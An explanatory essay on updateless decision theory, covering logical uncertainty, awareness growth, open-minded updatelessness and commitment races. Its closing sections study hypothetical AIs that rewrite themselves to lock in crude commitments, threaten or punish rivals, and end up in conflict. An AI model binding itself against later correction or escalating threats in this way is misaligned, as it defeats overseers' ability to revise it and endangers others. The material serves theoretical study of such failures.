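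Omega could take a copy of the agent's program, find the part that computes the digit of pi, and replace it with the answer "odd". This is easy enough if the program has a separate routine for computing pi. Omega would have a much harder time finding what to replace to learn what the agent would do if 1 were even, because so much of the agent's other reasoning depends on 1 being odd.

Another suggestion is to compare the lengths of proofs. Anything follows from a false statement, so once Omega has proved that the digit is even, it can prove both "if the digit is odd, the agent pays" and "if the digit is odd, the agent refuses". But if the agent's program is simple, Omega may be able to prove one of these directly from the program, without the long calculation of pi. Omega should then use the statement with the shorter proof.

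A commenter objected that this could penalise an agent just because the digit happened to have a very short proof. The reply was that a mathematical fact may work as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. An agent would have known that 1 = 1 before it could commit itself, so it's not clear that it should pay when Omega's "coin" is that simple.

Dai's own problem avoids part of this difficulty. Omega's method is one of the rules of Nesov's game, so a full statement of the game has to specify it. Anyone solving Dai's problem has to work out how the staples maximizer would judge the paperclip maximizer in the even world.

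### Does the agent have to forget that 1 + 1 = 2?

Dai saw a problem with either answer the paperclip maximizer could give. If it should act on a deal it would have made before it knew the millionth digit, perhaps it should also act on deals it would have made before it knew the first digit, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If it should refuse because the digit is odd, perhaps it should also refuse to exchange universes even before it knows the digit, when the exchange looks ten billion times better.

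Going back too far can be disastrous. Suppose a young agent is 90 percent sure that 7 × 8 is 54, and otherwise thinks it is 56. Somebody offers it $20 if the answer is 54, in return for $100 if the answer is 56. By the agent's own probabilities, the deal is worth

0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $100 = $8.

If the agent must always honour the deals it would have made at that age, it will keep paying $100 each time, long after it has learned its multiplication tables. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) makes this objection in general terms. Wyeth would not build a robot that way, because an agent bound by its early mathematical beliefs may follow a stupid strategy forever just because it was once wrong about mathematics.

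Demski offers a way to limit the damage, using a version of Nesov's game in which the coin may be biased. Every bias is equally likely at the start, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the one that counts. Omega asks for $10 if that toss lands heads, and pays $100 on tails if the agent would have paid on heads.

Whether the agent should pay depends on how Omega decides whether it would have paid. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use those tosses to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. With ten practice tosses, it should refuse only if all ten were heads, which puts the probability of another head at 11/12. But if Omega averages over what the agent would do after each possible series of practice tosses, the agent should always pay, because refusing after ten heads would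 also reduce its reward in cases where it saw a different series.

The agent should therefore learn from the practice tosses exactly when Omega takes them into account in the same way. To put this more generally, let *a* be a response to one possible observation. The expected value of adopting that response is

E(*u* | *a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × E(*u* | *a*, *o*),

where *u* is the agent's utility and the sum runs over all the observations *o* it might make. If adopting *a* hardly changes the probabilities of the observations, or the value of what happens after the *other* observations, the best response is the one an updating agent would choose.

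By this standard, an agent can nearly always use the fact that 1 + 1 = 2, because hardly anybody will reward it for what it would have done if the sum were 3. Demski doesn't yet know how to extend the result from coins to calculations. As an agent thinks, all its beliefs shift a little, so what it "observes" is more like a complete list of its beliefs than a single fact. The agent couldn't have assigned a probability to such a list in advance, because the list is far too long.

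### A small agent that writes a larger one

Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2016 that a limit on computation should determine which mathematical facts the agent ignores. An agent with very limited computing power chooses a program, and a successor with much more computing power runs it. The first agent can use any fact it can compute within its limit. It treats the results of longer computations as an updateless agent treats coin tosses, by deciding in advance how its successor should respond to each result. This is a form of logical updatelessness, which means choosing a policy without using certain mathematical facts, even if one later computes them.

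Under this proposal, an agent can use 1 + 1 = 2 and still ignore the millionth digit of pi. If the small agent can't compute the digit, it writes a program that hands control to the staples maximizer. If it can compute the digit, it writes a program that keeps control when the digit is odd.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent that is updateless about which logical theory it is in. The attempt failed because ignorance about the logical theory is different from ignorance about computations, which the agent needs to preserve. An agent may be certain of its axioms and still be unable to work out the millionth digit in time.

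Garrabrant noticed that the proposal describes any agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself, because such an agent starts out as a small agent choosing a program for a larger one. If the small agent follows a theory X, people on LessWrong call the larger one Son of X. Logical updatelessness and self-modification are then the same, at least for agents whose computing power grows.

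The proposal therefore doesn't settle which decision theory to use. A small agent that follows CDT will write a successor that ignores old predictions, while one that follows EDT may write something else. Garrabrant also found "Son of X" an unsatisfying description of an agent, because it is hard to tell what X would turn itself into, and the reasons for liking X may not apply to the result. One reply was that anyone who trusts X's decisions should also trust its decision to replace itself, and anyone who doesn't trust them has a problem anyway.

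### How much should the small agent compute?

Dai suggested something similar in 2011 but saw a difficulty. If the small agent computes too little, its probabilities for mathematical statements may be so erratic that it makes a terrible choice, but if it computes too much, it will learn facts that ruin its bargains.

Suppose the small agent is writing a successor for the game with $100 and $10,000, and the digit is in fact odd. It should write "pay" if its probability that the digit is odd is below 100/101, or about 99 percent.

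| How long the small agent computes | Its probability that the digit is odd | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no time | Perhaps 99.9 percent, for no good reason | Refuse |
| Long enough to have sensible beliefs about digits | About 50 percent | Pay |
| Long enough to compute this digit | 100 percent | Refuse |

The right amount of computation varies by problem. A limit that keeps the agent from computing the millionth digit will still let it compute the tenth, and may be far too low for it to judge a complicated contract. Dai also worried that competing AI builders would each give their small agents too little time, to commit sooner than the others.

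Garrabrant planned to leave the limit adjustable and prove that the agent does well if the limit is high enough and the problems are hard enough. He granted that this doesn't determine what the limit should be.

Demski gives a more concrete version in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. An inductor that has run for a short time chooses a policy for using the beliefs of one that has run for much longer. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why an agent can't simply use the later beliefs. In a game much like Nesov's, the agent knows a fact that an otherwise far more powerful predictor doesn't. The agent can't set that fact aside when deciding, so it takes a slightly larger sum and gives up its chance of a large reward. Choosing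 the policy early solves several problems of this kind, but Demski didn't expect it to provide much of the insight that a real solution would.

### Choosing what to learn from

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto describes a trade-off between learning the trillionth digit of pi, which might be useful in many situations, and cooperating with the version of oneself that would have found a different digit. Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never has to avoid learning the digit, because it can learn it and still act as its earlier self would have wanted. For example, it can use the digit to answer a quiz question and still pay Omega.

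Soto agreed, but thought the difficulty was deciding which later acts should depend on which later facts. An agent can't solve this by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. It has to choose beforehand, and agents with different early beliefs will choose differently. Soto's work with Demski led to the same "free parameter", which is what the agent should update on.

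One commenter proposed that agents should be updateless about observations but always learn from their own computations. Such an agent would pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss but refuse if Omega had used a digit of pi. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and the commenter was willing to accept some losses in exchange because games like the one with the digit seem rare. In those games, the agent could sometimes still commit in advance. Soto answered that bargaining between agents can create equivalent situations, and that other agents might exploit one that always learns from its computations.

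Soto also doubted that there is a sharp line between computations and observations. If the agent works out the digit in its head, that is a computation, but if it reads the digit off a calculator's screen, that is an observation. *Operationalizing FDT*, which tries to make functional decision theory (a descendant of TDT) more precise, has the same problem. In its proposed version, the agent never updates on observations but does update to some extent on logical arguments, so it has to treat its own reasoning differently from a calculator's output, a boundary the post calls "arbitrary and ugly".

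An agent using the same version pays the driver who rescues it from the desert, because it sets aside any facts that depend on its decision, including the fact that it has already reached the city. It doesn't pay Omega in the game with the digit, because the digit doesn't depend on its decision. To make it pay, one would have to add logical updatelessness separately.

Wyeth suggests using Son of EDT instead of trying to find the right early beliefs. This agent commits itself using everything it knows at the time, including all the mathematics it has done. It would probably have to do a lot of mathematics before it understood why it should rewrite itself, so its mathematical beliefs should be reasonably good by then. Wyeth admits that an agent able to rewrite itself from its creation could still do so while it knew almost nothing. Son of EDT would give its universe to the staples maximizer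 only if it had thought of the deal before computing the digit.

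## Discovering possibilities and principles not conceived before

Tom and the paperclip maximizer knew what they were uncertain about, so Tom could have planned for both a small universe and a large one, and the paperclip maximizer for both an odd digit and an even one. An agent can't plan this way for a possibility it has never thought of.

A person grows in awareness when they first think that they might be living in a computer simulation. If they already had the idea and then work out that certain assumptions make it likely, they have made a logical discovery, like computing a digit of pi. Real discoveries often mix the two. Most people had never thought of the law F = ma before they learned Newtonian physics, but some had already imagined that an object pushed in a vacuum might never slow down, and had thought it unlikely.

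The usual rule for learning doesn't cover awareness growth. When an agent learns that *E* is true, its new probability for any proposition *X* should be

P(*X* and *E*) / P(*E*),

where both probabilities are the ones it had before. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, use the example of a trip to the cinema. Suppose you are certain that the film will be either a thriller or a comedy, and then realise that it could be a drama. Your old beliefs contained no probability for "drama", and conditioning can't make room for one, because an agent that is certain of "thriller or comedy" stays certain of it whatever evidence comes in. Philosophers call this kind of growth an *expansion*. In a *refinement*, you split the possibilities you already had, for example by realising that the film's French might be easy or difficult.

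Being unaware of an event also differs from giving it zero probability. Schipper (2025) notes in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that someone who gives an event zero probability would happily bet everything they own against it. Someone unaware of the event has no opinion about its opposite either, so they wouldn't understand the bet.

The agent also cannot decide in advance how to respond to such a discovery. Pettigrew points out in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that as soon as you consider a particular way your awareness might grow, it has grown in that way.

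### A game of Chicken

Macé and colleagues contrast their *open-minded* agent, which revises its time-0 beliefs after such a discovery, with a *closed-minded* one, which ignores the discovery and keeps its old plan. Closed-mindedness is attractive because it is dynamically consistent, but it can leave an agent with no instructions, for example if the agent discovers a rule of the game that makes its planned move impossible.

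The example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve. Alice plays against a predictor that moves first but can predict perfectly how she will respond. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash.

If Alice updates on what she sees, she will swerve whenever the predictor dares, because −1 is better than −10. The predictor foresees this and dares. If she is updateless, she can choose the policy of always daring. The predictor then foresees that daring would cause a crash, so it swerves and Alice gets 0.

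Alice chose this policy when she believed that every predictor would respond sensibly to it. Suppose the predictor dares anyway, and it occurs to her that some predictors might be "crazy" and dare no matter what she does. Let *p* be the probability she now thinks she should have assigned, at time 0, to meeting a crazy predictor.

| What Alice does if the predictor dares | Result with a normal predictor | Result with a crazy predictor | Expected value |
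|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is the better policy if *p* is more than 1/10. If Alice thinks she should have considered the two types equally likely, daring is worth −5 and swerving −1. She then swerves if she is open-minded, but sticks to her plan and dares if she is closed-minded.

An open-minded agent doesn't always give in when its opponent dares. If Alice sets *p* at 5 percent, daring is worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she dares. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so this one must be crazy, and she is about to crash. She is like someone who takes Left in Bomb. She got a new idea from the predictor's move, but she doesn't use the move as evidence about which predictor she has met, whereas an Alice who updated would swerve however small *p* was.

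### Exploiting an open mind

A normal predictor can exploit this. Suppose Alice would set *p* at ½ if she thought of crazy predictors, and that seeing a dare would make her think of them. The predictor foresees that she will swerve if it dares, so it dares and she gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, it would have swerved and she would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary's best move is to make it aware of something, after which the agent's best available policy does worse against that adversary than its old policy would have done. (Both policies are judged by the agent's new beliefs.) They then define two versions of open-minded updatelessness:

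- An agent with the *ex-ante optimal* version works out, whenever its awareness grows, what its time-0 beliefs should have been. It follows the best policy by those beliefs, among the policies that fit what it has already done. "Ex ante" means judged from beforehand.
- An agent with the *unexploitable* version does the same unless the change would make it exploitable. In that case, it keeps to a policy that it found acceptable before the discovery.

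No agent can always be both optimal in this sense and unexploitable. When *p* is ½, only daring protects Alice from the normal predictor, and only swerving is optimal by her revised beliefs. Swerving costs her 1 if the predictor is normal and saves her 9 if it is crazy, so on average she gains

½ × 9 − ½ × 1 = 4.

The same conflict appears whenever changing policy hurts the agent in the cases where an adversary provokes the change, but helps it on average over all the cases it might have faced.

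Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version because they think the other one "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation". If Alice accepts that *p* should have been ½, a rule that makes her dare gives up 4 units of expected value to stop one kind of opponent from exploiting her. An Alice who had known about crazy predictors from the start would also have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have exploited her too, so the late discovery leaves Alice no worse off.

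Critics answer that this does little to protect an agent from threats. An opponent could adopt an outrageous strategy just to get it into the agent's revised beliefs, and the agent might then conclude that it should always have planned to give in. Refusing to update on the threat wouldn't help if merely hearing of it had the same effect as updating.

Giving the agent a new idea shouldn't be enough, though, because the opponent also needs the agent to think that the idea deserved a high probability at time 0. A dare may make Alice think of crazy predictors, but if it also moves *p* from 5 percent to 50 percent, she is treating it as evidence, which an updateless agent isn't supposed to do. She may not be able to avoid this, since anyone who has just watched a driver refuse to swerve will find it hard to judge how common such drivers should have seemed beforehand.

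Closing one's mind isn't a reliable defence either. Suppose Alice must respond to proposals for dividing $10 and commits to accepting anything above $2 because she fears ending up with nothing. It hasn't occurred to her that she could accept low offers only some of the time. If she accepted an offer of $3 with 70 percent probability, the proposer could expect only 0.7 × $7 = $4.90, and would do better to offer an even split. If she later thinks of this policy but keeps her commitment, a proposer who knows about the commitment will offer her just over $2.

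### When an open-minded agent would close its mind

An open-minded agent may still want to rewrite itself as a closed-minded one. Macé and colleagues think that at least one of these conditions must hold for it to do so:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent believes that staying open-minded could give it beliefs or preferences that it doesn't endorse now.
- The agent's surroundings respond differently to open-minded and closed-minded agents, other things being equal. Other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, for example, which makes it a more effective commitment.

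The condition about beliefs and preferences is similar to the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, which protects its current goals even if they are mistaken. An agent that distrusts its future discoveries can protect its current opinions in the same way. The condition about surroundings is most likely to matter to agents under pressure to commit before their rivals do.

It would be hard for Alice to calculate whether to close her mind. She can't list the discoveries she might make and work out the value of each, since she would then have made them. At best, she can have a general opinion about where new ideas tend to come from. If she expects most of them to come from people trying to manipulate her, she has some reason to ignore them. But if she expects most to come from learning that the world is more complicated than she thought, ignoring them will usually be a mistake.

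### What should the new beliefs be?

Alice's choice depends on *p*, so she needs some way of deciding what *p* should have been. The best-known rule for beliefs after awareness growth is *reverse Bayesianism*, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. Under this rule, an agent that becomes aware of new possibilities should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. If you thought a film was twice as likely to be German as French, you should still think so after realising that it might be a drama.

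Reverse Bayesianism has some appeal, but it wouldn't determine what Alice should do. Suppose she originally thought that 75 percent of predictors were cautious and 25 percent were bold, and that both kinds would respond sensibly to her policy. Once she thinks of crazy predictors, the rule requires only that she still consider cautious ones three times as likely as bold ones.

| | Cautious | Bold | Crazy | Value of daring | Best policy |
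|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 75% | 25% | None | 0 | Dare |
| One permitted revision | 72% | 24% | 4% | −0.4 | Dare |
| Another permitted revision | 45% | 15% | 40% | −4 | Swerve |

Even this weak requirement seems wrong in some cases. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, imagines that you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give a probability of ½ to the landlord and ½ to Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, you also give ½ to "a tenant is singing". Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" must stay equally likely, the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero.

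It would be natural to give each of the three people one third, which makes a tenant twice as likely as the landlord. An equal split would be absurd in Mahtani's second example, which has the same structure. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. Heads should obviously stay at ½, and the lion and Stonehenge should share the other half. A rule based only on the old probabilities and the new list of possibilities can't treat the two examples differently. They differ because of your background attitudes, such as your confidence that the coin is fair.

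A new possibility can also affect how plausible the old ones are. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who sees their partner, supposedly working late, enter their best friend's house and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the pair may be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less likely *relative to* a warm friendship, although the person was aware of both possibilities from the start. Steele and Stefánsson find it artificial to split this change into a growth in awareness that left the ratio alone and then some ordinary learning that changed it, because nothing happened after the suggestion for the person to learn from. They conclude that there is no general way to separate the beliefs that awareness growth affects from those it leaves alone.

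Defenders of reverse Bayesianism have tried to repair it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, allow a discovery to rule out states that the agent used to consider possible. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024) proposes that the agent work out which of its present propositions correspond to its old ones before it assigns any new probabilities. In the singer example, you would first have to decide whether "a tenant is singing" is still the same proposition as when Bob was the only tenant you could think of.

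Even an agent that accepts the rule may seem to break it if it has slight doubts about its own beliefs. Schipper considers an agent that always acts on whichever set of probabilities it trusts most. To put numbers on this, suppose it has 99 percent confidence in a set that gives some event a probability of ½, and 1 percent in a set that gives it ⅔. The agent then becomes aware of something new, and can extend each set in many ways to cover it. Suppose it divides its 99 percent equally among a hundred extensions of the first set but considers only one extension of the second. Each of the hundred gets 0.99 percent, while the single extension keeps the full 1 percent, so the agent now trusts that one most. The probability it acts on jumps from ½ to ⅔, although every extension preserves the old ratios. If the agent instead averaged over all the sets, its probability for the event would stay the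 same.

### How much does rationality require?

Pettigrew examines six arguments for conditioning on evidence and finds that they do not all have the same implications for awareness growth.

According to some of the arguments, you should change your beliefs by following the plan with the highest expected value, given your current beliefs. To calculate this, you need probabilities for the different things you might learn. You have no probabilities for the ways your awareness might grow, so these arguments don't constrain what you believe after it does.

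Other arguments show that your present probabilities should be an average of those you might end up with. This requirement is very weak, because it allows arbitrary changes that balance out. Suppose you give ½ to "Jan is on the left" and ½ to "Jan is on the right". You could plan, for no good reason, to lower the probability of the left to 5/12 if you learn to distinguish socialists from communists, as long as you would also lower the probability of the right to 5/12 if you learned to distinguish two kinds of conservative.

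The remaining arguments imply a stricter rule for refinements, that if you merely split an old possibility into finer ones, you should keep your old probabilities for everything you had already considered. But Pettigrew thinks it can be reasonable to break this rule. You might give probability ⅓ each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative because you know nothing about her, and then discover that there are two kinds of liberal. If you would have given ¼ to each of the four positions had you known of them at the start, you may do so now, which raises your probability that she is a liberal from ⅓ to ½.

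The strict arguments assume that you should still trust your old beliefs when you judge the new ones. Pettigrew argues that a discovery can lead you to stop trusting your old beliefs, and that no rule of rationality forbids this. It typically happens when you realise that you would have started with different probabilities if you had been aware of more. You usually lose trust only in beliefs related to the discovery. A new thought about Jan's politics, for example, gives you no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos there are.

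This is close to what an open-minded agent does when it asks what its time-0 beliefs should have been. But if Pettigrew is right, the question may have many acceptable answers. Two equally rational Alices could make the same discovery, one setting *p* at 5 percent and the other at 50 percent, and respond to the same dare in opposite ways. Philosophers who believe that evidence always supports exactly one set of probabilities can avoid this result, though they still have to say what the right probabilities are. De Canson, who holds that every case of growth is really a refinement, would reject Pettigrew's starting point.

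### Discovering new principles

Alice may also change *p* without thinking of any new kind of predictor. Suppose she first relied on the principle of indifference, which tells her to give equal probability to every possibility on her list. With "normal" and "crazy" on the list, *p* is ½. If she had split "crazy" into predictors that dare by mistake and predictors that like crashing, she would have had three types, two of them dangerous, and *p* would have been ⅔. She might decide that a probability shouldn't depend on how she happened to write her list. If she then considers how evolution would have shaped the minds of her likely opponents and arrives at a *p* of 2 percent, daring is worth −0.2 and she should go back to her original policy.

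Macé and colleagues think agents should plausibly be able to revisit their commitments after this kind of discovery. They leave open how an agent should handle the discovery and whether it should be equally open-minded about its values.

A later proposal, "really open-minded updatelessness", goes further by allowing any revision that a maximally wise version of the agent would endorse, including changes to its ideas about what probability is or what it means for a plan to be best. It is meant to let an agent make commitments early without tying them to its early philosophical mistakes.

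An AI might commit itself to doing whatever a maximally wise version of itself at time 0 would have wanted, but "maximally wise" is hard to define. To have a definition it can apply, the AI might say that this version has all the hypotheses, principles for setting priors and basic concepts that the AI has *now*, where "now" moves forward as it learns. This definition could accidentally lock the AI into Bayesianism, even though it seems very open-minded. If the AI later rejected parts of Bayesian epistemology and stopped thinking in terms of priors, its commitment would still require it to find the right prior and choose the best policy by it.

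A vaguer definition would avoid this problem, but the AI might not be able to work out what to do from it. The AI could leave the definition of wisdom to its later self, but then anyone who could influence its later philosophical views could also influence its commitments, and it may have no way to check whether those views are an improvement. At some point, it would have to decide that its definition was good enough to stop revising, given the drawbacks of thinking about it for longer.

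### When Omega keeps coming back

An agent may also have thought of a possibility from the beginning but given it far too much weight. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski argues that an updateless agent needs some way to correct this mistake.

In one example, a version of Nesov's game, Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the *same* coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 in every week in which the agent would have paid $100 after tails. By the agent's time-0 beliefs, each payment still has an expected value of $4,950, so a UDT agent pays forever. After a hundred weeks, it has paid $10,000 for the sake of $1 million it would have received only if the coin had landed heads. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

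Several commenters were not persuaded. One said the game is just like a single visit in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and another said UDT's behaviour in it seemed fine. Demski conceded that the example mainly persuades people who already agree, and he came to prefer an example about lizards.

Suppose that at time 0 the agent thought it equally likely that it would live on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they reward any agent whose policy is to update. On Earth, the agent will play Nesov's game once. If the lizards' reward is worth *L* dollars, then:

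- A policy of paying Omega is worth ½ × $4,950 = $2,475
- A policy of refusing is worth ½ × *L*

If *L* is more than $4,950, a UDT agent refuses to pay, even if it has lived on Earth for decades and knows that it will never meet a lizard.

The lizards work much like No-mega, and one can again reply that they were never very likely. But Demski points out that an agent has to start with a very broad range of hypotheses to learn what kind of world it lives in. That range will include many strange worlds, and UDT never lets the agent stop caring about them. So people who say that UDT "solves" Nesov's game are assuming that nothing else in the agent's initial beliefs interferes.

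A commenter objected that lizards who reward updating might be offset by others who punish it. Demski admitted overstating the problem, but doubted that everything would cancel out. Another commenter noted that an ordinary Bayesian could be just as badly misled by a belief in a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. Demski agreed that this is a problem, but thought that UDT has it as well as the lizard problem. An updating agent stops caring about Lizard World once it knows it lives on Earth.

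Demski considers, but does not fully endorse, one remedy in which time 0 moves forward. The agent is always updateless with respect to some earlier beliefs, but it eventually takes account of every fact it has learned. For example, it could always use the beliefs it had at half its present age. If the agent was 20 when it saw Omega's coin land tails, it would pay every week until it was 40 and then stop. At 40, it would still pay in a new game with a freshly tossed coin.

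Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself, because before the toss it would prefer a successor that went on paying after 40. Demski answers that an ordinary UDT agent with very broad initial beliefs would probably rewrite itself too, because it could see that it was unable to learn. The arguments that a UDT agent would not rewrite itself don't rule this out, since they rest on the assumption that it can find and carry out the policy that is best according to its initial beliefs.

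### Learning which prior to use

Demski's central argument concerns people who want to build a UDT agent and must choose its initial beliefs, or prior. They could give it their own, but they don't know exactly what these are. If they have narrowed them down to two candidates, and the agent will be able to work out which is right, they would want it to do so and then use that one instead of forever compromising between the two. The same applies to anyone who is still working out which prior they endorse, so they shouldn't simply follow UDT with their current best guess.

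cousin_it questioned whether this requires any departure from UDT. Suppose one envelope contains $100 and opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation will show which is which. An ordinary UDT agent can adopt the policy of doing the calculation and opening the right envelope, so it already learns whatever is useful.

Demski replied that this works only if each hypothesis applies just to the world where it is true. Suppose an AI gives equal odds to two hypotheses, that it should value rainbows and that it should value puppies, and will find evidence for whichever is true. It can make 100 units' worth of rainbows or 90 units' worth of puppies, since puppies are harder to make. But each hypothesis might be a "nosy neighbour", under which rainbows (or puppies) matter just as much in the world where the other hypothesis is true.

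| Policy | Value if each hypothesis counts only its own world | Value if each also counts the other world |
|---|---|---|
| Make whichever the evidence favours | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

With nosy neighbours, the AI makes rainbows even after learning that it should value puppies. Something similar can happen when an agent tries to learn which prior is correct.

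Demski also suggests treating the agent's initial hypotheses as parties to a bargain, so that none of them can make unlimited demands on the others. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will visit five times, using the same coin. The agent maximises the *product* of its wealth after heads and its wealth after tails, rather than its expected wealth. Maximising a product like this is a standard way to model a fair bargain.

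| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent should therefore pay twice and then refuse. Demski presents this only as a toy analysis. The side that wins after heads has nothing to offer the side that pays after tails, so a bargain makes sense only as part of a larger agreement between the hypotheses.

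A critic in the comments doubted that an agent can ever know in advance which facts are safe to learn from, since someone might punish it even for updating on which prior it endorses, which is also a fact about the world. Demski was willing to assume that no one does this, provided that the resulting theory still behaves fairly sensibly when someone does. The critic also thought it misleading to suggest that an agent could both learn and remain updateless, because it still has to choose between them each time Omega visits. The agent in the table refuses the last three times, so it keeps $300 after tails but forgoes $30,000 after heads.

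## How long to wait before committing

Suppose an agent expects to play Nesov's game with Omega once a year, and can profit only from coins tossed after it commits. Each game has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, so waiting three years to commit costs the agent $14,850 on average. It also misses three years of predictors who would have filled a box for it, and any bargains that both sides would accept only while they were ignorant.

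But an agent that commits early also locks in its mistakes, such as the young agent's belief that 7 × 8 is 54, or a prior that gives too much weight to lizards.

### A model of the delay

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Each year of delay costs the agent *c*. If it commits after *t* years, the chance that it fixes a serious error is *e* × exp(−*kt*), where *e* is the chance if it commits immediately (not the constant 2.718) and *k* is the rate at which further thought removes errors. The error costs *L*. The expected cost of committing after *t* years is therefore

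*ct* + *L* × *e* × exp(−*kt*).

Waiting a little longer adds cost at a rate of *c* and removes it at a rate of *keL* × exp(−*kt*). The agent should wait until the two rates are equal, which happens at

*t* = ln(*keL*/*c*)/*k*,

or commit immediately if this is negative.

In this example, the initial chance of an error (*e*) is 0.5, the rate at which that chance decays (*k*) is 1 per year, and the loss from an error (*L*) is 100. If each year of delay loses 5, the agent should wait ln 10, or about 2.3 years. By then the chance of an error has fallen from 50 to 5 percent, and the total expected loss, including the delay, is 16.5, compared with 50 if the agent commits immediately. If each year of delay loses 25, the agent should wait only 0.7 years and accept a 25 percent chance of an error.

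The best delay depends only weakly on how much harm an error would do. Doubling that harm justifies waiting only 0.7 years longer, and multiplying it by a thousand justifies waiting 6.9 years longer.

The model assumes that thinking for longer makes errors steadily less likely, which may not be true of an agent that also rewrites the way it learns. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers learners whose predictions are guaranteed to be probably nearly right, given enough data, whatever process produces the data. A self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity (roughly, the complexity of the patterns it can fit) of all the hypotheses its rewrites could lead it to consider. An agent that keeps giving itself richer hypotheses, each time for an apparently good reason, can end up with more than its data can test, so waiting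 longer might not make its commitments any safer.

The model also treats the loss from delay as fixed. In practice, much of that loss depends on what other agents are doing, and they may be in a hurry too.

### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. They don't care, for example, whether their options are poor because of somebody's past malice. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw its steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other's best option is then to swerve. Each therefore wants to commit before the other, although both would benefit from learning more first.

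An agent comes first, regardless of clock time, if the other learns of its commitment before making one of its own. The other may learn of it just by working out what such an agent would do, so an agent can lose the race by thinking too much about its opponent. Kokotajlo adds that going updateless is like making many commitments at once, so these agents have a strong incentive to do it as soon as possible.

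The invented numbers above can show how a race hurts two agents. Suppose each agent loses 5 for every year it delays, and whichever commits later also gives the other 20 for each year between their commitments. If they could agree on a date, they would both wait 2.3 years, with an expected loss of 16.5 each. But each would then gain by committing slightly earlier than the other. This stays true until they both commit at 0.7 years, with an expected loss of about 28.5 each. Neither gains anything from the other, and each has a 25 percent chance of locking in an error, compared with 5 percent if both had waited 2.3 years.

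The errors can also make each other worse. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about bullying and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

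Suppose that they have 100 units of energy to divide, and the second AI has no use for more than 50.

| Rule | First AI's share | Second AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 |

If the first AI commits to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and the second to the Nash rule, their demands add up to 116.7. Each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war. Either rule would have been fine if both had adopted it.

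Kokotajlo argues that agents could make such crude commitments because the race pushes them to commit before they are intelligent enough to see the problem. He is not very reassured that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans, because an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and might convince others more easily than a human could that the commitment was real. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

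An agent that commits second doesn't always lose. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined that you share a desert island with someone who always carries out his threats and has a bomb that could destroy the island. He forces you to work for him. You can free yourself by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats, because he would then gain nothing by threatening you. This fails if he has already threatened to ignore any such change in you, because he has then committed first again.

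Some people think only foolish agents get caught in these races. They argue that a sensible agent can treat an unfair demand as Alice could have treated low offers, and refuse just often enough to make it unprofitable. If the first AI demands 66.7 units, the second can accept with slightly less than 75 percent probability, so the first expects slightly less than 50 units. Even if the first AI can no longer change its demand, they reach a deal nearly three times out of four instead of never.

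But the second AI is relying on its own idea of a fair share. The first could equally have committed to punishing anyone who used a different idea of fairness, hoping that others would adopt its own. Each side wants the other to adapt. Dai, who has thought about the problem since 2009, is unsure that it has a good solution even in theory, and doesn't know how to turn this kind of response into a general decision theory.

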